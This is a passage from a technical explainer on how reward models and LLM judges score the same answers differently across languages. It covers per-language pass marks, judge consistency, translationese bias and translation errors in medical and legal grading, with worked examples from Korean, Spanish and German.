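The Bradley-Terry loss, as explained earlier, depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both answers in a pair are normally in the same language. Suppose a reward model adds a constant c to every Korean score. Its loss on a Korean pair is then

−log σ((r_w + c) − (r_l + c)) = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

and c has vanished. A model with c = 0 and a model with c = 5 fit the Korean data equally well and have the same pairwise accuracy in Korean. Adding more Korean pairs doesn't help. The constant would matter only if some pairs set a Korean answer against an English one, or if raters had marked single answers as good or bad, as they did for Wu and colleagues' summaries.

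The algebra shows that scores can shift between languages, but it doesn't predict which languages will score higher or give any reason to expect two reward models to shift in the same direction. It also doesn't apply to LLM judges, whose instructions specify a scale, such as 1 to 5. If their scores also shift between languages, something else must be the cause.

### The same answers in 23 languages

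Zhou and colleagues measured the shift in four judges and four reward models, using the English RewardBench and its multilingual translation, M-RewardBench. They scored only the rejected answer from each pair, because good answers score near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences. Rejected answers are also the ones a pass mark is meant to screen out. The sample had 100 answers per language in each of RewardBench's four sections.

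Averaged over the four judges, scores ran from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi, with English at 3.25 and Korean at 3.46. The spread is about 0.5 points, but without Hindi it would be about 0.3, since Greek comes second at 3.51. The reward models have no common unit, so the team rescaled their scores before averaging them. On that average, Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi scored highest and English lowest.

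Scores tended to be higher in languages with less available text. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's average score and its share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect reverse order. The association was weaker for the judges. The paper classes all 23 languages as high- or mid-resource, with Hindi and Arabic among the high-resource ones, so the result can't be assumed to hold for a low-resource language like Yoruba.

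The graders roughly agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest, but on little else. The language averages of two reward models built on the same Llama model correlated at 0.59, while for some other pairs of graders the correlation was near zero. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, gave English the highest scores of any language on code and mathematics.

For the hospital in Seoul, the useful comparison is between Korean and English. The table gives the average Korean score minus the average English score for the same answers, calculated from the paper's results.

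| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.22 | +0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +0.33 | +0.54 | +0.29 | +0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.45 | +1.14 | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | −0.23 | −0.17 | −0.13 | −0.36 |

Llama scored the Korean versions of the Chat Hard answers more than a point higher. M-Prometheus, the only one of the four trained to grade in many languages, scored Korean lower in every section. So the hospital can't use a published average to correct its own grader's scores.

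Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same general pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the languages they scored highest and lowest. Zhou and colleagues call them frontier judges, although both are well behind the leading models of 2026. On safety questions, GPT-4.1-mini gave its lowest scores in English, Korean and Japanese.

### One pass mark for every language

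Next, the team set a pass mark for each grader and section at the median score in part of the data, then applied it to the remaining answers in every language. If scores meant the same thing in every language, about half of the answers in each would pass.

On the Safety section, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B passed 23% of the rejected English answers and 67% of the rejected Ukrainian ones, so a filter with this pass mark would stop far fewer of them in Ukrainian. The model's pairwise accuracy differed much less, at 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. A developer who checked only the ranking would therefore miss the 44-point gap in pass rates.

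Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", where the better answer challenges the premise and the worse one accepts it. The model ranked the two answers correctly in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, below the pass mark, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. These raw scores are hard to reconcile with the median of −22.06 that the paper reports elsewhere for the same model on English safety prompts, so the acceptance rates are probably a better guide than the individual scores.

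The paper's main claim is that graders with more than 90% pairwise accuracy can differ by up to 43 points in acceptance rate. The two figures seem to come from different sections of the test. The 43.0-point gap matches the paper's result for Chat Hard, but its accuracy table covers only Chat and Safety. On Chat, four of the eight graders averaged above 90% across languages (BTRM Qwen 2 at 96.6%, Qwen 2.5 at 91.0%, M-Prometheus at 90.6% and Skywork-Llama at 90.1%). On Safety, the best average was 87.0%. Accuracy also varied more than the paper suggests, since URM Llama got only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs right.

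The evidence supports a narrower claim, that high pairwise accuracy does not show that a common pass mark is safe across languages. Even where accuracy was above 95%, acceptance rates differed by up to 34 percentage points between languages.

### How much of the shift comes from translation?

Gureja and colleagues, who built M-RewardBench, report translating the non-English texts with Google Translate and having humans check them, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe these texts as professionally translated by humans. If the first account is right, the English answers are originals and nearly all the others are machine translations. Translation can obscure the flaw that made an answer bad, and its quality varies between languages, so some of the shift may come from the texts themselves.

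Translation can't be the whole explanation, because Llama and M-Prometheus read the same Korean texts and their scores moved in opposite directions. Another possible cause is the judges' instructions, which the team also translated, giving the judges 23 versions of the rubric. But scores from the reward models, which had no rubric, shifted too.

Comparisons with human raters provide some evidence for the shift. According to the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hada and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 in nine languages and found that it tended to give high scores where human raters disagreed. This tendency was strongest in lower-resource languages and in those not written in Latin script.

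### Why would less familiar languages score higher?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that when a model is poor at recognizing good writing in a language, it grades answers in that language more leniently, which would raise scores rather than lower them.

To test this, they measured how improbable each answer was under the language model underlying the reward model. They took −log of the probability the model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) and added these values up over the answer. Across the 23 languages, the average total and the average score had a rank correlation of 0.81.

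This measure has a serious problem, because it's hard to tell whether a high total means an uncertain model or just a longer string of tokens. With URM's base model, the average surprise per token was almost the same in Hebrew (33.97) and English (33.52). The totals, 9,441 and 3,603, differ mainly because the model splits Hebrew into about 2.6 times as many tokens. Zhou and colleagues defend the total on the ground that the content is the same in every language, but that doesn't remove the ambiguity. The values also look wrong. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average about 12 per token, so 33 suggests an error in the calculation.

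Two measures that don't use token probabilities give better support. For the first, the team sampled five judgments of the same answer from a judge and measured how much they differed. Languages with more disagreement had higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.65 for Llama 3.1. The second uses URM, which produces five separate sub-scores. Disagreement among them correlated with the final score at 0.73 across languages and 0.92 across single answers. The 0.92 correlation is so high that the disagreement may simply grow with the score.

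Uncertainty also leaves part of the shift unexplained. Adding language as a second predictor alongside surprise significantly improved the prediction of scores in 15 of 16 combinations of reward model and section. If surprise raised scores, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. On Chat Hard, they scored higher in all 23 languages with BTRM Qwen 2 but lower in all 23 with URM. The shift seems to apply to the language as a whole rather than depend on the difficulty of particular answers, and its cause is still unknown.

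### A pass mark for each language

The simplest remedy is to move the pass mark. Write μ_L for a grader's average score in language L, μ for its average over all languages, and T for the common pass mark. The pass mark for language L becomes

T_L = T + (μ_L − μ)

In the invented example from the first section, two English answers scored 1.2 and 0.2, and their Korean translations scored 2.2 and 1.2. The average is 0.7 in English, 1.7 in Korean and 1.2 overall. Shifting a common pass mark of 1.0 by each language's difference from the overall average gives pass marks of 0.5 in English and 1.5 in Korean, so only the good answer now passes in each language.

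Zhou and colleagues tried this correction on their four reward models. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest acceptance rates across languages.

| Section | Gap with one pass mark | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Chat Hard | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |
| Average | 33.4 | 11.6 |

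On average, the correction removed 60.9% of the gap. The paper also reports that the correction eliminated all variation in average scores between languages, but subtracting each language's average necessarily makes the averages equal.

Part of the remaining gap is probably noise, since the highest and lowest of 23 rates will differ by several points by chance when each is based on 100 answers or fewer. But part of the gap is real, because scores were more spread out in English (a standard deviation of 5.92) than in Persian (4.69), and moving a pass mark can't remove that difference. Particular answers scoring unusually high or low in particular languages also accounted for 18.8% of the variation that remained after the correction. The team seems to have tested the correction on the same answers it used to calculate it, so the results on new answers would probably be a little worse.

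The hospital would face a harder problem, because it has no matched set of Korean and English answers. If it calculated the Korean average from whatever its chatbot writes in Korean, it could not tell whether a difference from the English average came from the grader or from the quality of the answers. If the Korean answers really were worse, their average score would fall, the formula would lower the Korean pass mark, and more bad answers would reach patients. A safer method, which needs no English answers, would be to have Korean physicians label a few hundred Korean answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and to choose the pass mark that keeps the unacceptable ones out.

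Any pass mark that varies by language also depends on identifying the language first, which fails on text that mixes languages.

### Do judges reach the same verdict in every language?

Even when a judge answers only yes or no instead of giving a score, its verdicts can change with the language. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on parallel texts in 25 languages, on tasks ranging from reading comprehension to translation. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, treating each language as a rater.

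The paper's abstract gives an average kappa of about 0.3, but the averages in its results table are lower, at 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was usually the most consistent judge. Aya Expanse, a model trained specifically for many languages, was not clearly better than the rest. Verdicts in Spanish and German agreed with the English ones more often than verdicts in lower-resource languages did.

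These kappas make the judges look less consistent than they were. Fu and Liu gave the judges only reference answers, which are supposed to be correct, so a good judge marks nearly all of them correct. Chance agreement is then so high that a few inconsistent verdicts bring kappa towards zero. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) reports the same problem in its own data. Readers can calculate the raw agreement from the kappa and the share of answers the judge marked correct.

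| Judge and task | Marked correct | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading comprehension | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 85.0% | 0.24 | 80% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 have almost the same kappa in this table, even though GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages 96% of the time and Llama's agreement was not far above the 50% expected by chance. The study shows real inconsistency in several judges, but its average kappa is a poor measure of how inconsistent they are.

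A judge can score consistently across languages and still be wrong, so its agreement with people is a separate question. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that Watts and colleagues (2024) found judges agreed less with people when scoring answers directly, especially in Bengali and Odia. This is a concern for anyone who wants a pass mark, because pass marks rely on direct scores.

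### Can voting or better instructions fix it?

If a judge's verdict changes between languages, one option is to ask it in several languages and take the majority verdict. *When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) tested this with a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, as the judge. About half of the answers it judged were correct, so guessing would score about 50%.

Fu and Lu also tried a more elaborate method. The judge translates the question and answer into other languages and gives a verdict with reasons in each. If the verdicts conflict, it reads all of them and their reasons, then judges again, for up to three rounds. With four versions, their chosen agreement threshold requires all four verdicts to match. The method needs no training, but it needs many more calls to the model. For comparison, they had the judge reconsider its verdict in the original language only.

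| Test | One verdict | Majority across languages | Reconsidering in one language | Reconsidering across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 58.6% | 49.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X | 67.0% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Wino-X-Mt | 49.0% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| XStoryCloze | 74.5% | 75.3% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
| Belebele | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX | 56.2% | 57.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

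Voting brought accuracy down to chance on two tests and raised it by about a point on the other four. The drop on Wino-X may have come from translation, because its questions depend on what a pronoun refers to, and a translated pronoun can give different clues. Reconsidering across languages raised accuracy by 1.4 to 6.0 points, though the judge got more than a third of the average gain when it reconsidered in just one language. Stronger models also gained, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet rising from 85.5% to 88.6% on XCOPA.

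Fu and Lu argue that disagreement between languages carries useful information, because the chance that at least one language gives the right verdict rises as languages are added. That chance would also rise with random guessing, since at least one of four coin tosses would give the right verdict 94% of the time. The accuracy gains are better evidence, but the reported kappas are less convincing. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on XStoryCloze, so its verdicts in any two languages should differ at most about 11% of the time. With half the graded answers correct, that implies a kappa of at least 0.78, but the paper reports 0.29.

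Changing the instructions has less predictable effects. Mehrabi and colleagues tested nine kinds of prompt on four open-weight judges in 27 languages and collected over a million scores, mostly for reference answers. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, and the choice of prompt only 1.2%. The interaction between the two explained another 5.6%, so a prompt that suits one judge may not suit another.

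Translating a grader's instructions into the language of the answer can change the score even when the answer is identical. It raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points on a scale of 1 to 5 and lowered Aya's by 0.32, with a drop of 2.16 in Yoruba. On machine translations involving African languages, translated instructions gave Gemma its best correlation with human ratings, 0.46, while Aya's fell to 0.22, its worst. Native speakers had checked only some of the translated prompts, so bad wording may explain part of Aya's decline.

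These results make the shift in Zhou and colleagues' judges harder to interpret, since 0.83 points is more than the whole spread of their language averages. Mehrabi and colleagues also found that the gap between languages had no fixed direction. When asked to reason step by step, the judges scored English answers an average of 0.21 points higher than those in low-resource languages, but when the prompt gave its instructions in English, they scored English answers 0.13 points lower. This doesn't contradict the higher scores that Zhou and colleagues found for bad answers, because reference answers already score near the top and leave little room for inflation. Since the gap depends on the prompt, a hospital's pass mark for a judge is valid only for the prompt used to set it.

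### Newer judges

Recent models are far more consistent, at least on questions with a definite answer. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) compared GPT-6.1, Qwen3.8-27B and Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that outputs a probability for each permitted verdict instead of text. Each judge was given 311 multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one, and judged whether the answer was correct. Because half the answers were wrong, the problem with kappa in Fu and Liu's study doesn't arise here.

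| Judge | Fleiss' kappa across 23 languages | Same verdict as in English | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Korean | Accuracy in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 0.95 | 97.8% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 93.1% |
| Jev | 0.81 | 93.4% | 93.6% | 90.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.63 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

The two weaker judges erred in opposite directions. In low-resource languages, Jev accepted many wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These made up 8.25% of all the answers, or about one in six of the wrong ones. Qwen's new errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. So judges don't always accept more answers in lower-resource languages, and a hospital would have to find out which way its own judge errs. In a filter on medical answers, accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones.

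Jev's probabilities also show the difference between ranking and level. Liu and colleagues report that it gave a correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one about equally often in Tajik (96.0%) and Arabic (95.7%). This measure doesn't depend on a cut-off. With the standard cut-off of 0.5, however, Jev's verdicts were less accurate in Tajik (87.1%) than in Arabic (90.7%). A different cut-off for Tajik would probably recover some of that accuracy without changing the model.

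Another way to set a pass mark is to use the judge's confidence. When Liu and colleagues kept only verdicts to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.95, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 89.6% to 99.2%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. The rest would have to go to a stronger judge or a person. Sending GPT-6.1 the tenth of answers on which Jev was least confident raised accuracy to 92.7%. Sending only some answers may be worthwhile, because GPT-6.1 cost about 32 times as much per answer as Jev on this task.

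Grades from 1 to 5 were much less reliable. On open-ended answers in 47 language varieties, all three judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3. The correlation was around 0.5 in Korean and around 0.1 in Polish, for GPT-6.1 as well as for the cheaper judges. Jev chose the same grade as the human rater 36% of the time. Even its most confident grades, fewer than 2% of the total, matched only 69% of the time. Liu and colleagues compared languages only on the yes-or-no verdicts, so a hospital that wants GPT-6.1 to grade Korean answers from 1 to 5 would still have to do its own testing to learn what each grade means.

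## What does translation do to a grade?

Translation can change a grade in two ways. A poor translation makes it harder for a grader to tell a good answer from a bad one, which in published tests has lowered pairwise accuracy by between 1 and almost 11 points. Translation can also change what an answer says, so that the grader judges a different answer from the one the chatbot gave. This is probably rarer with good translation systems, but it matters more in medicine and law, where one word can make an answer wrong.

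Translation drift is a change in meaning, emphasis or style that occurs in translation and can affect the grade. It can enter in four places.

| What someone translates | Error it can cause | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The preference pairs that train the grader | The grader learns to reward the translator's style | Show the grader a native and a translated version of the same answer and see which one it scores higher |
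| The benchmark | The translation hides the flaw in the worse answer, and the grader loses points for missing it | Have native speakers choose between the answers again, or repeat the test with another translation system |
| The rubric or reference answer | The grader applies a criterion that the physician never wrote | Have a professional who works in that language read the translated version |
| The answer, turned into English for grading | The grader passes a wrong answer or fails a right one | Grade a sample in both languages and have a bilingual professional read the cases where the grades differ |

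A mistake in a rubric affects every answer to the question, but it's the easiest to find because there is only one text to read. A hospital with thousands of translated answers can't check them all, though a mistake in one affects only that answer.

### How much accuracy does a weaker translation cost?

Gureja and colleagues measured the gain of 1 to 3 points from better translation by running ten graders on two versions of RewardBench, one translated with Google Translate and the other with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model. The best score was 83.5% with Google Translate and 81.2% with NLLB. The gap was widest for graders tuned with direct preference optimization (DPO).

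A difference of 1 to 3 points is at least as large as the gap between English and other languages for the best graders of 2025. If a grader scores two points lower in Korean than in English, the translation may account for the whole difference. The team did not test a human translation, so we don't know how many points were lost because of Google Translate itself.

*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger effect in judges given an image, a question about it and two answers. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to translate the questions and answers from English into 24 languages, then repeated part of the test with two weaker Gemini models as translators. The table shows the accuracy of one judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, with each translator. LaBSE and CometKiwi are automatic measures of translation quality.

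| Translator | LaBSE | CometKiwi | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.85 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.83 | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 0.74 | 58.1% |

The first two translators scored almost the same on the automatic measures, but the judge was 4.4 points less accurate with the second. Accuracy also varied more across languages. For the smallest judge, the variance across languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2 with the weakest translator, an increase in standard deviation from about 1.3 points to 3.6.

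The order of the judges was the same with all three translators, and Laskar and colleagues conclude that their findings about languages reflect the judges and not the translations. The evidence supports this conclusion for the order of the judges, although all the judges in this check were versions of Qwen3-VL. But the size of the gap between languages changed a lot with the translator, so the evidence doesn't support the conclusion for that finding.

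A strong judge can help show whether a score fell because the translation lost information or because the grader is weaker in the language. On the Gemini 3 Pro version, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69.6% in English and 62.0% in Kazakh, while GPT-5 scored 81.7% and 80.6% on the same items. GPT-5 found the better answer almost as often in Kazakh as in English, so the translation must have kept most of the information needed. Most of Qwen's 7.6-point loss therefore seems to come from its weaker Kazakh. A hospital could run the same check with the strongest judge available before attributing a low score to its own grader.

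### Can an automatic check find a bad translation?

Laskar and colleagues flagged translations that scored below 0.75 on the automatic measures. A person inspected each flagged item by translating it back into English. If the translation was bad, the team translated the item again with different settings. They dropped the item if its score stayed below 0.75.

This should catch garbled text. It's much less likely to catch one wrong word in a long answer, because these measures score the text as a whole. A translation that changed "5 mg" to "50 mg" could still score well.

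Gureja and colleagues also tested whether graders could pick the better of two translations, using translations that human translators had scored from 1 to 6. The easy pairs set the best translation of a text against the worst, and the hard pairs used two translations with closer scores. Each translation direction had 100 pairs of each kind. These are GPT-4o's results.

| Direction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
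|---|---|---|
| German to English | 87% | 71% |
| English to German | 95% | 61% |
| Chinese to English | 91% | 77% |
| English to Chinese | 98% | 80% |

With only 100 pairs, 61% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Newer models probably do better, but a hospital should test them on the small differences that matter to it, because success on the easy pairs is weak evidence that they can detect those differences.

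Some flaws disappear in translation. Gureja and colleagues removed a question that asked for corrections to an English sentence with a misplaced comma. A competent translator would write a correct Korean sentence, leaving nothing to correct. Similarly, when a hospital translates its chatbot's Korean answers into English for grading, the translator may tidy up a clumsy or ambiguous answer, so the grader reads a clearer answer than the patient does.

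### Do judges favour machine-translated text?

Translationese is the recognisable style of translated text. If judges score it too highly, a chatbot could get better grades by writing Korean that sounds translated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this bias in 30 languages, ten each with a lot, a moderate amount and little available text, in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*.

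The experiment used 200 items per language from Belebele, a reading comprehension test. For each item, the judge saw a request, such as one to write a reading test in Chinese, and two responses. One was the reference text from Belebele, and the other was the same text after the translation model NLLB had translated it into another language and back (back-translation). The two versions differed in length by at most 5%. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

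The team's measure, bias severity, uses only the pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict both times:

S = (pairs in which the judge chose the machine version in both orders) / (pairs in which it chose the same version in both orders)

If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 pairs and chooses the machine version in 40 of those 160, S is 40/160 = 0.25. The 40 inconsistent pairs don't count.

For GPT-4o, severity was low in languages with a lot of text and much higher in languages with little. Zhang and colleagues call this a severe bias in favour of machine translation. That reading has three problems.

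The main problem is that a judge that can't read the language would also get a high score. A judge that guesses chooses the machine version in both orders a quarter of the time and the human reference equally often, so its S is 0.5. Only a score above 0.5 shows that a judge chose the machine version more often than the reference. The paper's detailed results, which cover several judges built on Qwen3, contain no score above 0.472, the score for Yoruba. These judges chose the reference more often in every language, and their high scores in low-resource languages could mean only that they had trouble telling the two texts apart.

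The reference texts are also a poor sample of native writing. Belebele contains the same passages in 122 language variants, and the originals are in English, so the Korean or Yoruba reference is a human translation. According to an appendix to the paper, references may be "high-quality translated" text. For every language except English, the Belebele experiment compares human translation with machine translation, so it doesn't test how a judge treats an answer first written in Korean.

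The team also used two datasets that have less of this problem. Aya contains answers to open-ended requests, and XL-Sum contains news summaries. Neither is a set of parallel translations.

Finally, the detailed results come from a version of the test in which the machine text also contained a planted error. One example from Aya is a Chinese question about the nutritional value of oil. The reference answer recommends moderation to avoid eating too much fat, while the altered answer recommends it to increase fat intake. The wording is otherwise identical. A judge that chooses the altered answer has missed a serious error, but its choice has nothing to do with translationese.

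The study does show that judges are less reliable at recognising the better text in low-resource languages. The problem looks small in Korean, where the Qwen3 judge, before any further training, chose the machine version in about 8% of its consistent verdicts on both Belebele and XL-Sum.

### Closeness to English and predictability

Zhang and colleagues suggest that judges mistake two properties of machine translation for quality. One is closeness to English. The team compared the model's internal representation of a text with its average representation of English texts, layer by layer:

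LAS(x) = (1/L) Σ_l cos(h_l(x), c_l)

Here h_l(x) is the representation of text x at layer l, c_l is the English average at that layer, and L is the number of layers. The cosine is 1 if h_l(x) and c_l point in the same direction. The team subtracted the machine version's score from the human version's. A lower difference means the machine version was closer to English relative to the human version, and the lower the difference, the more often the judge chose the machine version.

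An appendix reports the opposite, that judges chose the machine version more often as the difference rose. It also describes the difference differently, as how far a translation departs from the structure of its source. The two accounts can't both be right if they refer to the same quantity, so the evidence for closeness to English is unclear.

The other property is predictability. The team measured how much each text surprised the model when it had already seen the English version:

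CSS(x) = −(1/T) Σ_t log P(x_t | x_en, x_1 … x_(t−1))

T is the number of tokens, x_t is the token at position t, and x_en is the English version. Dividing by T avoids the length problem in Zhou and colleagues' totals. If the machine version scores 2.0 and the human version 2.5, the ratio of machine to human score is 0.8. The ratio tended to be lower when judges chose the machine version.

This fits the team's explanation, but a fluent translation is also easier to predict than a clumsy one, so the judge may have been right to choose some of these texts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on translated text makes the problem worse, but acknowledge that they can't trace it to particular training data because developers' training methods are too varied and opaque.

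### DIBJudge

DIBJudge is the team's attempt to train a judge that ignores signs of translation. During training, an encoder turns the input into two separate representations. The judge bases its verdict on one of them. The other collects signs of translation, and the finished judge doesn't use it. The training loss has four parts:

L = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_disc

- L_task is the ordinary error in predicting the right verdict.
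- L_compress penalises the judge's representation for keeping more information about the input than it needs.
- L_bias trains the other representation to recognise closeness to English and predictability.
- L_disc is the sum of the squared covariances between the two representations. Lowering it pushes signs of translation out of the one the judge uses.

The weights β, γ and λ set how much each part counts.

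The separation seems to work. A simple classifier could tell human from machine text with 82.4% accuracy when it used the representations of an ordinarily fine-tuned judge. Its accuracy fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing, when it used the representation that DIBJudge uses for its verdicts. A more complex classifier might still be able to tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues report that, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DIBJudge reduced bias severity by an average of 80% on Belebele, 56% on Aya and 75% on XL-Sum. They also say the improvement was strongest in low-resource languages, but their per-language results don't support this. The table shows the average severity with ordinary fine-tuning and with DIBJudge, calculated from those results.

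| Test | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 0.074 to 0.012 (−84%) | 0.085 to 0.013 (−85%) | 0.117 to 0.097 (−17%) |
| Aya | 0.103 to 0.043 (−58%) | 0.138 to 0.055 (−60%) | 0.266 to 0.164 (−38%) |
| XL-Sum | 0.086 to 0.022 (−74%) | 0.110 to 0.012 (−89%) | 0.168 to 0.069 (−59%) |

The paper prints 0.123 for XL-Sum's mid-resource languages, but its own rows give 0.110. The reduction was proportionally smallest in low-resource languages on all three tests. In Amharic on Aya, severity rose from 0.201 to 0.225. These results come from the version with planted errors. The headline averages may come from the version without them, which could explain some of the mismatch.

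DIBJudge also reduced biases unrelated to translation. The correlation between an answer's length and its rating fell from 0.553 to 0.314, and the judge favoured its own model's answers less. It may be a better judge overall, which would lead it to choose fewer answers with planted errors whatever their style.

On M-RewardBench, the 8-billion-parameter DIBJudge scored 91.4%, compared with 88.6% for an mR3 judge of the same size trained on the same data. In Korean, the two scored 91.5% and 88.5%. On MM-Eval, which isn't simply a translated test, their Korean scores were 87.2% and 84.5%. A hospital choosing between the two has reason to prefer DIBJudge, even if it's uncertain why it does better.

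### "Once" on a medicine label

The word "once" means eleven in Spanish. This is a known hazard on medicine labels that mix English and Spanish, because a Spanish speaker may read "once a day" as an instruction to take eleven tablets.

Suppose a doctor prescribes one blood-pressure tablet a day, and the patient asks a chatbot in Spanish how often to take it. The hospital translates the chatbot's answers into English and grades them against the reference "one tablet once a day".

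| Chatbot's answer | What a Spanish speaker reads | English translation | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tome una tableta una vez al día* | Take one tablet one time a day | Take one tablet once a day | Pass |
| *Tome una tableta once al día* | Take one tablet eleven a day | Take one tablet once a day | Pass |

In the second answer, the chatbot has left the English word "once" in a Spanish sentence, where it means "eleven", so the patient could take a dangerous overdose. The translator copies "once" into the English sentence, where it's correct, and the grader receives two identical answers. A better translator might not help, because it could work out what the chatbot meant and write the same sensible English sentence.

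The same word can also make a correct answer fail. Suppose another patient has to take a tablet at eleven in the morning, and the chatbot writes *tome la tableta a las once*. If the translator leaves "once" untranslated, the English says "take the tablet at once", and the grader fails the answer for giving the wrong time. This mistake is less worrying than the false pass, and current translation systems should rarely make it because *a las once* is ordinary Spanish.

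Suppose the hospital grades in Spanish but translates its rubric from English. If the criterion "says to take the tablet once a day" becomes *once al día*, which means "eleven a day", the grader may fail the correct answer, *una vez al día*. Laskar and colleagues' check, translating the rubric back into English, would probably miss the mistake because *once al día* could come back as "once a day". A Spanish-speaking pharmacist would notice the error immediately, and a simple program could flag every Spanish text in which "once" appears near a dose.

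### *Besitz* and *Eigentum*

German law distinguishes *Besitz*, actual control of a thing, from *Eigentum*, the legal right to it. The usual English terms are "possession" and "ownership". A tenant has *Besitz* of a flat, while the landlord has *Eigentum*. A loose translation may turn both words into "property".

Suppose someone unknowingly buys a stolen bicycle from the thief. Under German law the buyer gets *Besitz* but not *Eigentum*, and the owner can demand the bicycle back. A law firm asks its chatbot what the buyer has acquired and grades the answers in English.

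| | German | Loose translation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | *Der Käufer hat nur Besitz erworben.* | The buyer has only acquired property. |
| Wrong answer | *Der Käufer hat Eigentum erworben.* | The buyer has acquired property. |
| Right answer | *Der Käufer hat Besitz, aber kein Eigentum erworben.* | The buyer has acquired property, but no property. |

After translation into English, the wrong answer matches the reference almost word for word, so the grader passes it. The grader fails the right answer because its translation contradicts itself. A client who relied on the wrong answer might refuse to return someone else's bicycle.

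A better grader can't solve this. Write T for the translator and g for any grader that sees only the translation. If two answers a and b have the same translation, then

T(a) = T(b), so g(T(a)) = g(T(b))

and the two answers get the same grade, however different they were in German.

A better translation can solve it. The firm can give the translator a glossary that renders *Besitz* as "possession" and *Eigentum* as "ownership", or have the translator keep the German terms in brackets. The glossary has to cover every distinction that matters, so a German lawyer should write it.

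Grading in German keeps the two words apart, but the grader may still confuse their meanings, because everyday German often blurs the difference. *Hausbesitzer*, for example, usually means a homeowner, although it contains *Besitz*. A grader trained on ordinary text may treat the terms as synonyms. The firm could test this with pairs of answers that differ only in the legal term, and run the same pairs through the English workflow to see which workflow makes fewer mistakes.

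### Grade the original or an English translation?

Translating answers into English makes sense only if the grader is better in English by more than the translation costs. Write A_en for a grader's accuracy in English, A_L for its accuracy in language L and d for the accuracy lost in translation. The gain from translating is then roughly

gain = A_en − A_L − d

The results for newer judges in the previous section give an idea of the first two terms. A perfect translation could add at most about 1 point in Korean and 4 in Yoruba for GPT-6.1, and about 5 and 21 points for Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker judge.

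The loss from translation, d, depends on the translator. In Laskar and colleagues' test, replacing the best translator with the next best led to a loss of 4.4 points. They were translating out of English and using a different kind of judge, so the figure is only a rough guide. It suggests that the hospital in Seoul has little to gain from translation if it can use a strong judge. A clinic working in Yoruba with a small local model could gain a lot if it has a good Yoruba translator, which is harder to find than a good Korean one.

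Translation also affects the pass mark. Translating every answer into English stops the grader from scoring Korean text more generously than English text, but it may score English machine-translated from Korean differently from English written by a chatbot. The hospital would have to set its pass mark using translated answers whose Korean originals physicians have labelled, and reset it whenever it changes the translator.

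It would also have to estimate how often the translator changes the medical meaning. Automatic quality scores don't give this rate, so a bilingual physician has to read a sample. If the physician reads n translations and finds no such change, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). Even if a sample of 300 contains no changes, the translator could still be altering the meaning of 1% of answers.

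| Workflow | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the original answer | The grader sees the words the patient or client will read, including any slips | Accuracy, if the grader is weak in the language; each language needs its own pass mark |
| Translate the answer and grade it in English | The grader works in its strongest language, and staff who read only English can review its reasons | Errors that the translator hides or introduces; patients' text goes through a second system |
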